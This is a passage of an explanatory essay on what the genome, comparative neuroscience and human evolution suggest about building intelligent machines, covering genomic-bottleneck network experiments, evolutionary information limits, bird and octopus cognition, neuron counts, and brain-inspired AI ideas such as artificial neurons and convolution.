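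On the photographs, the generated network started with a higher score than an ordinary network, but from there it improved no faster than an ordinary one that had been trained to the same score. Zador had hoped in 2019 that a bottleneck would lead to networks that learn quickly, and this result did not show that.

Generated weights gave mixed results when the task changed. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing more slowly than one with random weights, perhaps because digits are too simple for a network to learn anything general about images from them. With weights generated for the photographs, a network learned to read house numbers as quickly as one that inherited all the trained weights, although the small networks that generated the weights had 92 times fewer parameters. When only the first layer carried over, the generated version learned faster, reaching 50 per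 cent in 3.2 passes through the data instead of 4.8.

The clearest benefit appeared in a simulated cheetah that had to run forwards. Ordinary training often produced a cheetah that tumbled on its head or slid along on its back. Cheetahs controlled by the compressed networks ran normally, and they adapted sooner when the researchers made gravity 50 per cent stronger. But the networks in this task were compressed only about fivefold.

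These experiments show that compact rules can produce ready-made skills, but not that natural selection could find those rules. The large network's training feeds back into the "genome", as if children inherited what their parents had learned. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic and say they used it for efficiency. Their compression also falls far short of the 600,000-fold that a human brain seems to require. They argue that larger networks should compress further, because each unit's label grows slowly with network size, from 10 binary digits for 1,000 units to 37 for 86 billion. The label length sets a minimum size for the generator, but nobody knows how much larger it must be to generate a useful brain.

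### A cortex that starts out useless

Zador's examples may concern only a small part of the brain. Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, objects in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026) that Zador never considers whether the cortex might learn in a completely different way from the brainstem. Byrnes proposes that more than 90 per cent of the human brain "learns from scratch", meaning that its output at birth is no more useful to the animal than random output would be. He includes the cortex and the striatum beneath it, which together make up about 80 per cent of the brain's volume, and the cerebellum at the back of the head, which adds about 10 per cent.

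Inborn behaviour would then come mainly from the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region just above it. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run. A colt could therefore take its first steps even if its cortex had no inborn knowledge.

On Byrnes's account, the cortex is not a blank slate, because the genome still provides its learning rules, the large-scale wiring between regions, and settings such as how fast each region learns. Inborn parts of the brain can also direct the learning. A young bird's brainstem might contain a test for good song but no instructions for singing, and the bird could then find the right notes by trial and error. Such a test may well take fewer genes than the muscle commands that produce the song. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a similar idea that its writer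 reached in 2016, prompted by advances in artificial neural networks. The idea was that evolution probably built many specific cost functions, or measures of error, which might train different parts of the cortex.

Newborns provide some evidence for Byrnes's view. He cites a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex doesn't control a baby's eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes control gradually over the first year and beyond. But the age at which a skill appears doesn't show whether it was learned. Teeth and beards also appear well after birth, without learning, and a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn. The basic observations are also disputed. Textbooks report that newborns copy an adult who sticks out his tongue, but newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music,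 so they may not be copying.

Experiments on rewired cortex test more directly whether each region has a fixed job. Mriganka Sur and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the pathway that normally carries sound to the cortex. Cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. When a light was visible only through the rewired pathway, the ferrets responded to it as a light rather than a sound. Their new visual map was less orderly than a normal one, and they saw less sharply. The function of a patch of cortex evidently depends a great deal on its input, although the operation doesn't show that the patch had no function beforehand.

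Byrnes draws a similar conclusion from anatomy. The cortex looks much the same everywhere, yet it handles sight, speech and planning. He thinks one learning method with different inputs could explain this, but doesn't see how a set of ready-made skills could. Zador also cites the similarity between visual and auditory cortex, as evidence that the genome passes on general rules, so the two agree on more than Byrnes's criticism suggests.

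Byrnes bases his most distinctive argument on the genomic bottleneck. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. He doubts that a genome of under a gigabyte could specify the exact inputs of each one, and he suspects that the inputs are random on a small scale. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the wiring of a comparable structure, but Byrnes isn't sure that the wiring is random in vertebrates. If it is, the cells that receive the mixed signals can't use them until they have learned what each one means.

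Zador's best counterexample to Byrnes's view is that monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces the first time they see them. Byrnes would have to attribute this preference to circuits outside the cortex. Anatomists can't yet settle the disagreement because they don't know which connections in a newborn's cortex already do something useful.

### Does a short genome mean a simple brain?

In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that the brain is simpler than people think. He started with the genome's 800 million bytes, removed the repetition to get 50 million, and assigned half of those to the brain. He estimated that these 25 million bytes amount to about a million lines of code. The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called the premise "utterly false". He described the genome as a collection of molecular tools with some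 conditional logic, and said that a brain emerges only as billions of cells interact with one another and their surroundings.

Myers gave the example of RHEB, a protein of just 184 amino acids. Nobody can tell what it does by reading its sequence. Biologists had to do experiments to learn that it helps control how cells multiply and how it interacts with other proteins. Myers also complained that no one could yet calculate how a protein folds. AI has since solved that problem, as Worden (2022) notes in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, but a protein's shape doesn't reveal everything it does in a living cell.

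Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He claimed only that the genome limits how much information a brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) answered that no brain exists before such interaction, because the visual cortex needs light to develop properly and the motor system needs to work against gravity. The post called Myers too harsh but mostly agreed with him.

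Part of the quarrel disappears if we write out what the limit says:

bits to describe a newborn's brain ≤ bits in the genome + bits to describe everything else that shapes it

"Everything else" includes the egg, the womb, the laws of chemistry and many accidents. The accidents could take a lot of bits to describe, but an engineer needn't copy them exactly, since identical twins have different wiring and both twins' brains work. The egg's machinery is largely proteins that the mother's genome encodes. The laws of chemistry are short to write down, although calculating their effects in billions of cells is far beyond any computer. Kurzweil's limit is therefore reasonable as a statement about length.

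The genome's small size is weak evidence that the brain's design is simple. A gene can be short because chemistry folds the protein it encodes. A programmer without that chemistry has to write out what the protein does, which might take far more than a few bytes. Kurzweil's conversion from bytes of DNA to lines of code is therefore unjustified. The real number of lines could be higher, or lower if most brain genes do jobs that a machine doesn't need.

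In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) added that the number of transistors in a computer chip doesn't limit the complexity of the software it runs. This is a good objection to anyone who expects the genome alone to produce an adult mind. But unlike a chip, which doesn't write its own software, a child picks up a language by listening. Language models have since strengthened Kurzweil's case, because the program that trains one is tiny compared with the billions of parameters it produces.

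### How much can selection write?

Many letters in the genome could change without doing any harm. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, start by counting only the parts where small changes tend to reduce an individual's chances of surviving and reproducing. These parts make up at least 7 per cent of the human genome. That is 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 English books and close to Kurzweil's compressed figure.

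Counting two bits for each letter that matters is an unreliable way to measure how much design a genome contains. Suppose a genome of 5 million letters starts as a random sequence, and the effect of each letter depends on all the others. On average, only about 17 beneficial mutations spread before the population reaches a point where any further single change is harmful. Every letter then seems to matter, so the count gives 10 million bits. But selection has altered only about one letter in 300,000, and the rest are as random as they were at the start. Real genomes lie somewhere between this extreme and one in which every letter acts independently. The count may therefore greatly overstate how many essential choices an engineer has to get right.

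Other researchers have asked how quickly selection can add information to the genome. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, imagines two parents with 16 children, of whom only two can survive to breed if the population stays the same size. Cutting 16 children to two means halving the number three times, so selection supplies at most 3 bits. He puts the usual figure for mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation.

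Worden derived the same kind of limit in 1995. If each pair has *N* offspring, the long-term gain is less than about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation. He counts only information that appears in the animal's body or behaviour. For example, a species that goes from an even mix of blue and brown eyes to all blue has gained one bit. He allows a tenth of a bit per generation for the brain and assumes 100 million generations since brains began. This gives an upper limit of about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, on the design information in any animal's brain.

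The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, each of *G* positions in the genome is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and the less fit half dies. In a random population, the number of good positions varies by about √*G* between individuals, so removing the lower half raises the average by a similar amount. Sexual reproduction then reshuffles the survivors' genes, restoring the variation so that the next generation can make the same gain. With 100 million positions, selection could add about 10,000 bits per generation.

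Worden calls MacKay's model absurd because the effects of genes don't simply add up. If one enzyme in a chain of reactions fails, the whole chain fails, so he suggests that fitness is more like a product than a sum. But MacKay's model depends only on how animals rank in fitness, and multiplying the effects of genes can give the same ranking as adding them. Worden's objection is strongest where one bad part makes the whole system fail. He concedes that his own proof isn't rigorous.

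Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection changes the odds of different genetic outcomes from what they would be without it. The gain in one generation is at most

*k* × *N* × *C*

where *N* is now the size of the population, *C* measures how much fitness varies within it, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction. Strong selection on a single gene is inefficient and may yield only one bit per unit of *C*. Weak selection can yield up to *N* bits, because it nudges the odds slightly at little cost and can do so for many genes at once. In one simulation with 40 organisms and 1,000 genes, selection maintained 88 bits in total, although it gave each gene only a slight bias. Hledík and colleagues say that Worden's limit came out so much stricter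 because he left out chance.

If 10,000 animals breed in each generation and their relative fitness has a variance of 0.1, the general limit is about 1,400 bits per generation. Over Worden's 100 million generations, that would allow more than 20 times as many bits as the human genome can hold. The true gain may be far below this limit, since mutation also destroys information. But Worden's 1.25 megabytes is at best a low estimate, and the firmest limit is still the genome's 775 megabytes.

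### What the limit tells an AI designer

The difference between 1.25 and 775 megabytes matters less to an AI designer than it seems to, because teams of programmers already write software across that range. With either figure, probably nobody has to specify 100 trillion connections by hand. If the genome can hold only rules for growth and learning, a designer can look for similar rules and let training supply the rest. Byrnes expects the learning rules to be much easier to understand than a trained brain, for the same reason that a training program is easier to read than the network it produces. Some of the brain's design may also be optional. People have lived independently and held jobs without a cerebellum, which normally contains more than half of the brain's neurons.

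The limit does not measure how much computation or experience the rules require. A one-sentence instruction to master Go can take a computer weeks to carry out, and a child with a normal genome still needs years of conversation to learn to speak well. A short program can also be hard to find. A 25-megabyte file contains 200 million bits, so the number of possible files of that size has about 60 million digits, and almost none of those files would produce anything that learns.

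## What do the brains of clever animals have in common?

The size of the genome limits how long the instructions for building a brain can be, but it doesn't show which instructions matter. Comparing animals that evolved intelligence separately can help identify them. If a clever animal lacks some feature of the human brain, a mind at that animal's level doesn't need the feature, and an engineer can probably leave it out. If every clever animal has the feature, it may be necessary.

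Missing features are better evidence of what intelligence requires than shared ones. One clever animal without layers in its brain would show that layers are optional, at least for the things that animal can do. Clever animals may share a feature by coincidence. If an optional feature appears in half of all lineages, the chance that three randomly chosen lineages all have it is one in eight. A researcher who checks 40 such features in three lineages should therefore expect about five to look essential.

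Animals may also share a feature because they inherited it. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* argues that these animals can all hold information in mind for a short time because their last common ancestor could. In the experiments it describes, an octopus saw a signal for whether to turn left or right at the end of a passage. Octopuses usually turned the correct way, even after delays of up to two minutes. But they also kept to the wall on the correct side, so they may have relied partly on posture instead of memory. If the ability is that old, it did not evolve separately in octopuses and people.

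### Layers, clusters and arms

The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain in any animal with a backbone. In mammals most of it is neocortex, a sheet with six layers of neurons that handles perception, planning and, in people, language. Birds have dense clusters of neurons instead. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), anatomists a century ago took these clusters as a sign that most bird behaviour was reflex. An octopus has no pallium, and its brain forms a ring around its gullet.

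| | Humans | Crows and parrots | Common octopus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last common ancestor with humans | n/a | About 320 million years ago | More than 500 million years ago |
| Neurons | About 86 billion | 1.5 billion (rook) to 3.1 billion (blue-and-yellow macaw) | About 500 million |
| Where most of them are | Cerebellum | Forebrain | Arms |
| Six-layered cortex | Yes | No | No |

Mammals have about one neuron in the cortex for every four in the cerebellum. The balance is very different in birds. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every one in the cerebellum, and that songbirds, which include crows, have about one.

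Most of an octopus's neurons are outside its head. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* puts three fifths of them in the arms, while *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* puts about 350 million there, which is closer to 70 per cent. The central brain has 45 to 50 million. About 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the arms and the large lobes behind the eyes, too few for the brain to supervise every sucker. The brain selects an action, and the arm's own neurons control the details. An animal evidently doesn't need a single central processor to be able to open jars.

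Birds are a less certain example of a clever brain without layers, because *NSF Workshop Report* cites evidence that the sensory parts of the bird pallium have some layers and columns. The octopus is a clearer example, but its abilities are the least like ours.

The most promising similarity may be in how brains store memories. Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2023), in *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe*, traced the wiring in a tiny block of the lobe that octopuses use to form long-term memories. About 1.8 million fibres bring signals into this lobe and fan out to some 22 million small cells, which converge on about 65,000 large output cells. The zoologist J. Z. Young had already noticed that this layout resembles the memory centre of an insect and the hippocampus, which mammals need to form memories.

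The details differ, however. Each of the small octopus cells takes its signal from one incoming fibre, so it can't combine several signals. A much rarer type of cell gathers dozens or hundreds of inputs and probably damps the output. Spreading signals over many cells before learning from them therefore seems to be a useful design, but it may not require each cell to mix signals.

### Testing ravens, apes and octopuses

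This is of little use to a designer unless the animals are as clever as people think, and it is hard to devise a test that is fair to both animals with beaks and animals with hands. In one simple test of self-control, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube through the open ends. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall.

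*Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) reports that ravens did as well on this test as chimpanzees, whose brains are more than 25 times as large. Chappell suggests that neuron counts could explain the result, because songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size. But by these figures, a chimpanzee should still have about twelve times as many neurons as a raven. Perhaps the test is too easy to show a difference between the two species. Experience also affects the scores, since four of the other bird species improved over the trials.

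*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) tested ravens on a much broader set of 15 tasks, adapted from a test for apes. In one task, an experimenter shakes an empty cup, and the raven has to infer from the silence that the food is in the other cup. Eight ravens took part at four months old, and seven of them continued until 16 months. They scored about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on tasks involving quantities, cause and effect, and social skills, but not on spatial tasks. They had reached this level by four months.

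Two people who had raised the ravens by hand ran the tests, so these birds may have been unusually good at reading human behaviour. Some of the labels are also overstated. The tasks under "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think or want, include following a person's gaze, which Pika and colleagues regard as only a precursor. Still, seven birds doing well on a wide range of tasks is better evidence than one bird known for a single trick.

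In *Pull or Push?*, Richter, Hochner and Kuba (2016) designed a puzzle around octopuses' natural tendency to seize an object and pull hard. They put a piece of shrimp in an L-shaped box and fitted one leg of the box into a tight hole in a partition. The corner of the box jammed in the hole, so the octopus had to lever it through. Once an octopus could do this reliably, the researchers replaced the clear partition with an opaque one, then turned the box upside down, and finally set it at a random angle in each trial.

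All seven octopuses passed every stage, and six of them passed the last one on the first day. The angle of the box made no measurable difference. Richter and colleagues conclude that the octopuses had found a general strategy and weren't relying on trial and error. But an octopus that twisted the box until it gave way would also do equally well at every angle. Learning was sometimes slow, and one animal needed 24 days, at ten trials a day, to master the first version of the puzzle.

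Octopuses do worse at tasks that suit them less. In an earlier experiment, they failed to learn to pull a lever for food, which rats learn readily. *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides* reports that only three of nine animals learned to unscrew the cap of a test tube with a shrimp inside. The evidence for intelligence is therefore weaker in octopuses than in ravens, which also weakens any design idea based on octopus intelligence.

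### Did birds and mammals inherit the same circuit?

In the 1960s the anatomist Harvey Karten traced the connections in the brains of pigeons and other birds. He found that a large cluster in the pallium, the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), has circuits much like those of the mammalian neocortex, and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. A few decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos, found that the DVR and the neocortex grow from different parts of the pallium, and concluded that they had evolved separately. Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 added new evidence.

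Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared chicks, mice and geckos. In all three animals, signals from the senses pass through three kinds of neuron in the pallium. Receiving neurons take in signals from the thalamus, a relay deeper in the brain. Integrating neurons combine the signals, and output neurons send the result elsewhere. The researchers gave the embryos a chemical that dividing cells absorb, to see later when different neurons had formed.

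The circuits form in different orders. In a mouse's neocortex, the output neurons form first, then the receiving neurons, then the integrating neurons. In a chick's DVR, the receiving neurons form first. Chicks have a second circuit in the hyperpallium, a region that grows from the same part of the embryo as the neocortex. There, when a neuron forms doesn't predict its job. Geckos have one circuit that forms in the same order as the mouse's neocortex and another that forms in the same order as the chick's DVR, although this result comes from only two or three embryos at each stage.

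Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits evolved separately and came to resemble each other. This depends on the assumption that an inherited circuit keeps developing in the same way. They acknowledge that other biologists judge common ancestry by the genes a mature cell uses, regardless of where in the embryo the cell came from.

Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) used that kind of evidence in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*. They recorded which genes were active in 91,829 cells from the pallium of adult chickens, and compared them with cells from mice and lizards. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, were mostly of the same types in all these animals. Excitatory neurons, which make others more likely to fire, were similar in the hippocampus but had diverged in most other regions. One exception was the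 mesopallium, a part of the bird pallium whose neurons resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. In the 2024 draft, the team called this resemblance a homology, meaning that the cells descend from the same ancestral type. In the version published in *Science*, they claim only that the cells use similar genes.

Zaremba and colleagues also found that neurons from two different parts of the chick embryo become more alike as they mature. Where a neuron originates therefore doesn't reliably predict what it will do, so the order and place of development are weaker evidence about ancestry than Rueda-Alaña and colleagues think.

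The third paper, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, examined enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses. The researchers trained neural networks to recognise the enhancer patterns typical of each cell type. Again, the inhibitory neurons of birds and mammals matched closely, the excitatory ones matched to varying degrees, and the mesopallium most closely matched the deep layers of the cortex.

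Specialists interpreted the same results differently. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thought the findings fit Karten's ideas better. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* still describes the conflict as unresolved. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* compared turtles and geckos and found signs that the common ancestor of reptiles, birds and mammals already had a DVR. Birds may have enlarged this structure while mammals enlarged a different one.

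Whether the circuit evolved twice or was inherited affects how much weight it deserves as a design hint. If it evolved twice, this kind of brain may need the sequence of receiving, combining and sending out, but if both groups inherited it, it may just be an old arrangement that worked well enough to keep. The inhibitory neurons are probably inherited, so their similarity doesn't show that evolution would arrive at them again. The differences among excitatory neurons are easier to interpret. As Bastienne Zaremba put it, "You can build the same circuits from different cell types," so an engineer evidently doesn't need to copy the exact cells of a mouse to build a machine as clever as a chicken.

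### Does the number of neurons explain intelligence?

If brains can differ this much in their parts and layout, the number of neurons may matter more than either. The research group AI Impacts tried to compare the influence of neuron count with that of brain structure in *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence*. The group had 83 people read descriptions of how four animals behave in the wild, with clues to the species removed where possible. The squirrel monkey and the blue-and-yellow macaw each have just over 3 billion neurons, about twice as many as the owl monkey and the grey parrot.

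Overall, the readers judged the two animals with more neurons to be more intelligent, mainly because those animals use tools. They didn't rate either birds or primates higher as a group. We should expect this if the number of neurons matters more than the brain's layout, but opinions about four animals can't establish that. Biologists have also studied some species in the wild far more than others, and readers can't take into account behaviour that nobody has recorded.

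The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has produced much better neuron counts. She dissolves brain tissue into a liquid and counts the cell nuclei in a sample. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so a brain with ten times the mass has much less than ten times as many neurons. In primates, the neurons stay about the same size, and their number rises almost in step with the brain's mass. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she reported that humans fit the primate pattern, with roughly as many neurons as expected in a primate brain of that size. A rodent would need a brain of about 35 kilograms to have as many.

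Some people saw this as a reason to build larger neural networks. If the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made bigger, perhaps human intelligence didn't need a new design. Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* argued that engineers had no particular reason to copy the columns of the primate cortex, since birds do as well per neuron without them. The post added that if AI ever worked the way animal brains do, its abilities should rise roughly in line with computing power.

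Language models have since improved greatly as developers made them larger, but that success makes the argument from brains look stronger than it is, because a brain can have an ordinary number of neurons and still be wired unusually.

Humans also have only about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that, given enough data, a language model's prediction error is proportional to *N*^−0.076, where *N* is its number of parameters. Tripling *N* therefore reduces the error by about 8 per cent. Small falls in error can bring useful new abilities, and brains may gain more from size than language models do. Even so, tripling the number of neurons seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between cracking nuts with stones and building telescopes.

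Elephants and whales are the best-known exceptions to any simple rule relating intelligence to the number of neurons. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in its cerebellum. Its cortex has only about 5 billion, compared with 15 or 16 billion in ours, so counting only the cortex ranks people above elephants. This is partly justified, because people can live independently without a cerebellum. But AI Impacts points out that the cerebellum seems to contribute to thought as well as movement. Excluding it just because the total ranks elephants above people would be unjustified.

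Pilot whales are harder to explain. A Slate Star Codex post cites an estimate of 37 billion neurons in their neocortex, more than twice the human number. The same post quotes a review by Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth, who think that intelligence depends on the number of neurons, how densely they are packed, and how fast signals travel between them. Whales and elephants have widely spaced neurons and slow fibres, while crows and parrots have small neurons close together. This would account for both the whales and the birds, though a formula with several factors can fit a short list of animals fairly easily. Pilot whales may also be cleverer than they seem, since an animal that has no hands and lives in deep water has few ways to show what it can do.

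For AI, these exceptions suggest that communication between parts may limit a system as much as the number of parts does. They also contradict Moravec's 1976 claim that every animal whose behaviour suggests near-human intelligence has about a hundred billion neurons. He ranked some birds with the highest mammals, but a rook has 1.5 billion neurons.

### From ape to human

The ancestors of people and chimpanzees separated about 6 million years ago. A chimpanzee's brain has a volume of around 400 cubic centimetres and ours about 1,350, and most of the growth came in the last 2 or 3 million years. Where the two genomes can be lined up letter by letter, they differ at about 1.2 per cent of positions, or some 35 million letters. About half of these changes happened in the human lineage, and most of those probably had no effect.

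Six million years is about 240,000 generations of 25 years. At Yudkowsky's rate of one bit per generation, selection could have added 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes, about 5,000 words of text. Looser limits allow far more, but under any of these limits the change was small compared with what our ancestors already had. Its consequences were enormous, and AI forecasters disagree about why.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky inferred from human evolution that each improvement to a mind doesn't make the next one much harder to find. Our ancestors' brains kept growing over millions of years, though natural selection didn't become vastly stronger. A larger brain takes more energy and makes birth more dangerous, so each increase must have brought enough benefit to outweigh these drawbacks. If the returns had shrunk steeply, growth should have slowed or stopped well before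 the human level. He thought that an AI able to improve its own design might therefore gain ability very quickly.

A weak point in this inference is that selection favours traits that increase the number of surviving offspring, not intelligence as such. If people compete for mates and allies, being slightly cleverer than the neighbours could be a great reproductive advantage, even if each increase in brain size made people only a little better at solving problems. Brain growth shows that the benefits of larger brains kept exceeding the drawbacks, but it doesn't measure how much intelligence each extra gram added.

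Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, made a different objection in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Evolution selected chimpanzees for finding food, climbing, fighting and raising young, not for developing technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at science or at sharing knowledge could go unused for millions of years. Once our ancestors lived in a way that made those abilities useful, evolution could improve them quickly. Christiano thinks people are also better than chimpanzees at the things chimpanzees evolved to do, but by a much smaller margin.

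He doesn't expect the same kind of leap in AI, because developers try to make every system useful from the start. If a simple change would add a valuable ability, they will probably make it before long. His argument is strongest for abilities that developers can measure and sell. They may still overlook an ability whose value nobody has noticed.

Another explanation is based mainly on cultural learning, which means acquiring skills and knowledge from other people and passing them on. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends this explanation in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Moravec suggested something similar in 1976, writing that modern humans are perhaps not the most intelligent animals individually, but are the species in which culture has had the greatest effect.

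A simple model shows how culture could turn a small change in the brain into a large change in what people can do. Suppose that each generation keeps a fraction *r* of what the last one knew and discovers an amount *a* for itself. Knowledge then rises until losses cancel discoveries, at a level of

*a* / (1 − *r*)

If people keep half of what their parents knew, the total levels off at 2*a*. If they keep 90 per cent, it levels off at 10*a*, and if they keep 99 per cent, at 100*a*. Going from 90 to 99 per cent makes each person only slightly better at learning from others, but the group ends up knowing ten times as much, even if nobody gets better at making discoveries.

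### Evidence that separates the explanations

If people mainly have better general-purpose minds, they should beat apes at all sorts of unfamiliar problems, whereas their lead should be largest in learning from others if the main difference is cultural learning. Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared children aged two and a half with chimpanzees and orangutans, using the set of tests later adapted for ravens. According to Pika and colleagues, the children and the chimpanzees did about equally well in tasks about the physical world, such as space, quantities and causes, but the children did far better in the social tasks.

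This supports the cultural explanation, but the study compared toddlers with chimpanzees whose average age was ten. The children's brains still had years of development ahead, so a lead in physical reasoning might appear later. Testing adults wouldn't settle this, because by then they have learned from other people how to count, use tools and solve puzzles. The experimenters were also human, which may have helped the children in the social tasks.

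In the 1940s and 1950s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki almost as their own child, but after years of training she could say only about four words. A chimpanzee's throat is badly suited to speech, and later apes did better with hand signs, but none has learned a language as a child does. Growing up among humans is evidently not enough for an ape to absorb their culture as a child would. Our ancestors' brains must have changed in ways that made this possible, although those changes needn't have improved every kind of thinking.

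The dates help distinguish Yudkowsky's inference from its rivals. Much of the growth in our ancestors' brains came after the first stone tools, which appeared at least 2.6 million years ago, when those brains were less than half the size of ours. Larger brains may have remained useful because there was more and more worth learning. If so, the benefits stayed high because the surroundings changed, as Christiano's argument would suggest, and the growth is weak evidence of how hard it is to improve a mind in unchanging surroundings.

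People had brains of about modern size by 300,000 years ago, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000. Accumulated knowledge, rather than better brains, explains most of the change over that period. A language model learns from a written record that took thousands of years to build up, so it already has much of the benefit that culture gave our ancestors. A second gain of that size would have to come from another source, such as machines that make discoveries and share them with one another faster than people can.

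## Which ideas in today's AI came from brains?

Language models draw heavily on human culture, but people disagree about how much of AI came from the study of brains. A similarity between a brain and a program doesn't show that the idea came from brains, because engineers may have reached the same solution on their own and noticed the similarity afterwards.

A stricter test counts an idea as borrowed from brains only if the biological finding came before the invention, the inventors used that finding, and the system works worse without the copied feature. The last condition is needed because engineers can copy a feature faithfully and gain nothing from it. Even if an idea passes, engineers might have thought of it a few years later without studying brains.

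### Artificial neurons

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, trying to explain how nervous systems process information, treated each neuron as a switch that either fires or stays silent. They showed that such cells could carry out logic. A cell that fires only when two signals arrive together computes "A and B", and one that fires when either arrives computes "A or B". In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that learning strengthens the connection between two neurons when they are active together.

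Both ideas went into Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which the US Navy unveiled in 1958. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes how the machine read holes in punched cards and learned to predict whether the next hole would be on the left or the right. It changed its connection weights according to whether its predictions were correct. Rosenblatt took from biology the general idea that learning changes connections, but he had to work out the procedure himself because Hebb's rule makes no use of correct answers.

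The historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 theory, which treated neurons as switches, is "complete rubbish" as an account of real nervous systems. Even a maggot has a neuron with 130 inputs that fires faster the further the maggot's body stretches, so its signal is graded. The outputs of units in modern artificial networks are also graded, which makes these units slightly more like the maggot's neuron than McCulloch and Pitts's switches were. But it takes an artificial network of five to eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron.

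A network needs the neuron's threshold, or something that plays the same role. A unit that doubles its input, followed by one that triples it, does the same thing as a single unit that multiplies by six. Stacking more layers of such units therefore makes a network no more capable than one layer. A rule that treats small and large sums differently, such as replacing negative sums with zero, removes this limit. Artificial neurons therefore pass the test, although the part that passes is only a rough approximation of the cell.

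### Convolution

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began publishing recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to a bar or edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Others responded to the same pattern anywhere within a small area, as if they were combining signals from several cells of the first kind. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima wrote a program based on this arrangement, with layers that alternated between detecting patterns and pooling the results. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits. Networks of this kind, called convolutional networks, came to dominate computer vision in the 2010s.

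A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the whole image. Suppose a filter has the weights −1, 0 and 1. Its output is zero for three neighbouring dots of equal brightness, such as 4, 4 and 4. For 4, 4 and 9 its output is 5, so the filter detects places where the image gets brighter from left to right.

Reusing one filter everywhere saves an enormous number of parameters. Take an image of 28 by 28 dots and a layer of 576 units, each meant to detect the same kind of pattern in a different place:

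| Design | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit sees the whole image | 576 × 784 | 451,584 |
| Every unit sees its own patch of 5 by 5 dots | 576 × 25 | 14,400 |
| All units share one set of 25 weights | 25 | 25 |

Restricting each unit to a small patch follows Hubel and Wiesel and cuts the number of weights by a factor of 31. Sharing the weights cuts it by a further factor of 576 but contradicts their data. If the cortex shared its weights, its cells would be shifted copies of one another. Gershman (2024) notes in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* that the cells in Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper differed in shape, in which eye they responded to, and in the size of the area they covered, from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field. The brain also has no obvious way to copy a synapse's strength from one part to another, whereas a computer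 can easily use one stored number in 576 places.

The layered design has a second source. At about the time of the perceptron, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge imagined a recognition system as a crowd of demons. The lowest demons scream when they see a simple feature, such as one leg of the letter A, and higher ones listen for combinations of screams. He described this before Hubel and Wiesel showed that the cortex does something similar. But Fukushima did work from their recordings, so convolution meets the second condition.

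Whether convolution passes the third test depends on the amount of training data. Google's Vision Transformer of 2020 has no convolutional layers. It did worse than good convolutional networks after training on about a million photographs, and slightly better after training on 300 million. The convolutional structure borrowed from brains is a useful inductive bias, but enough training examples can replace it.

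### Experience replay

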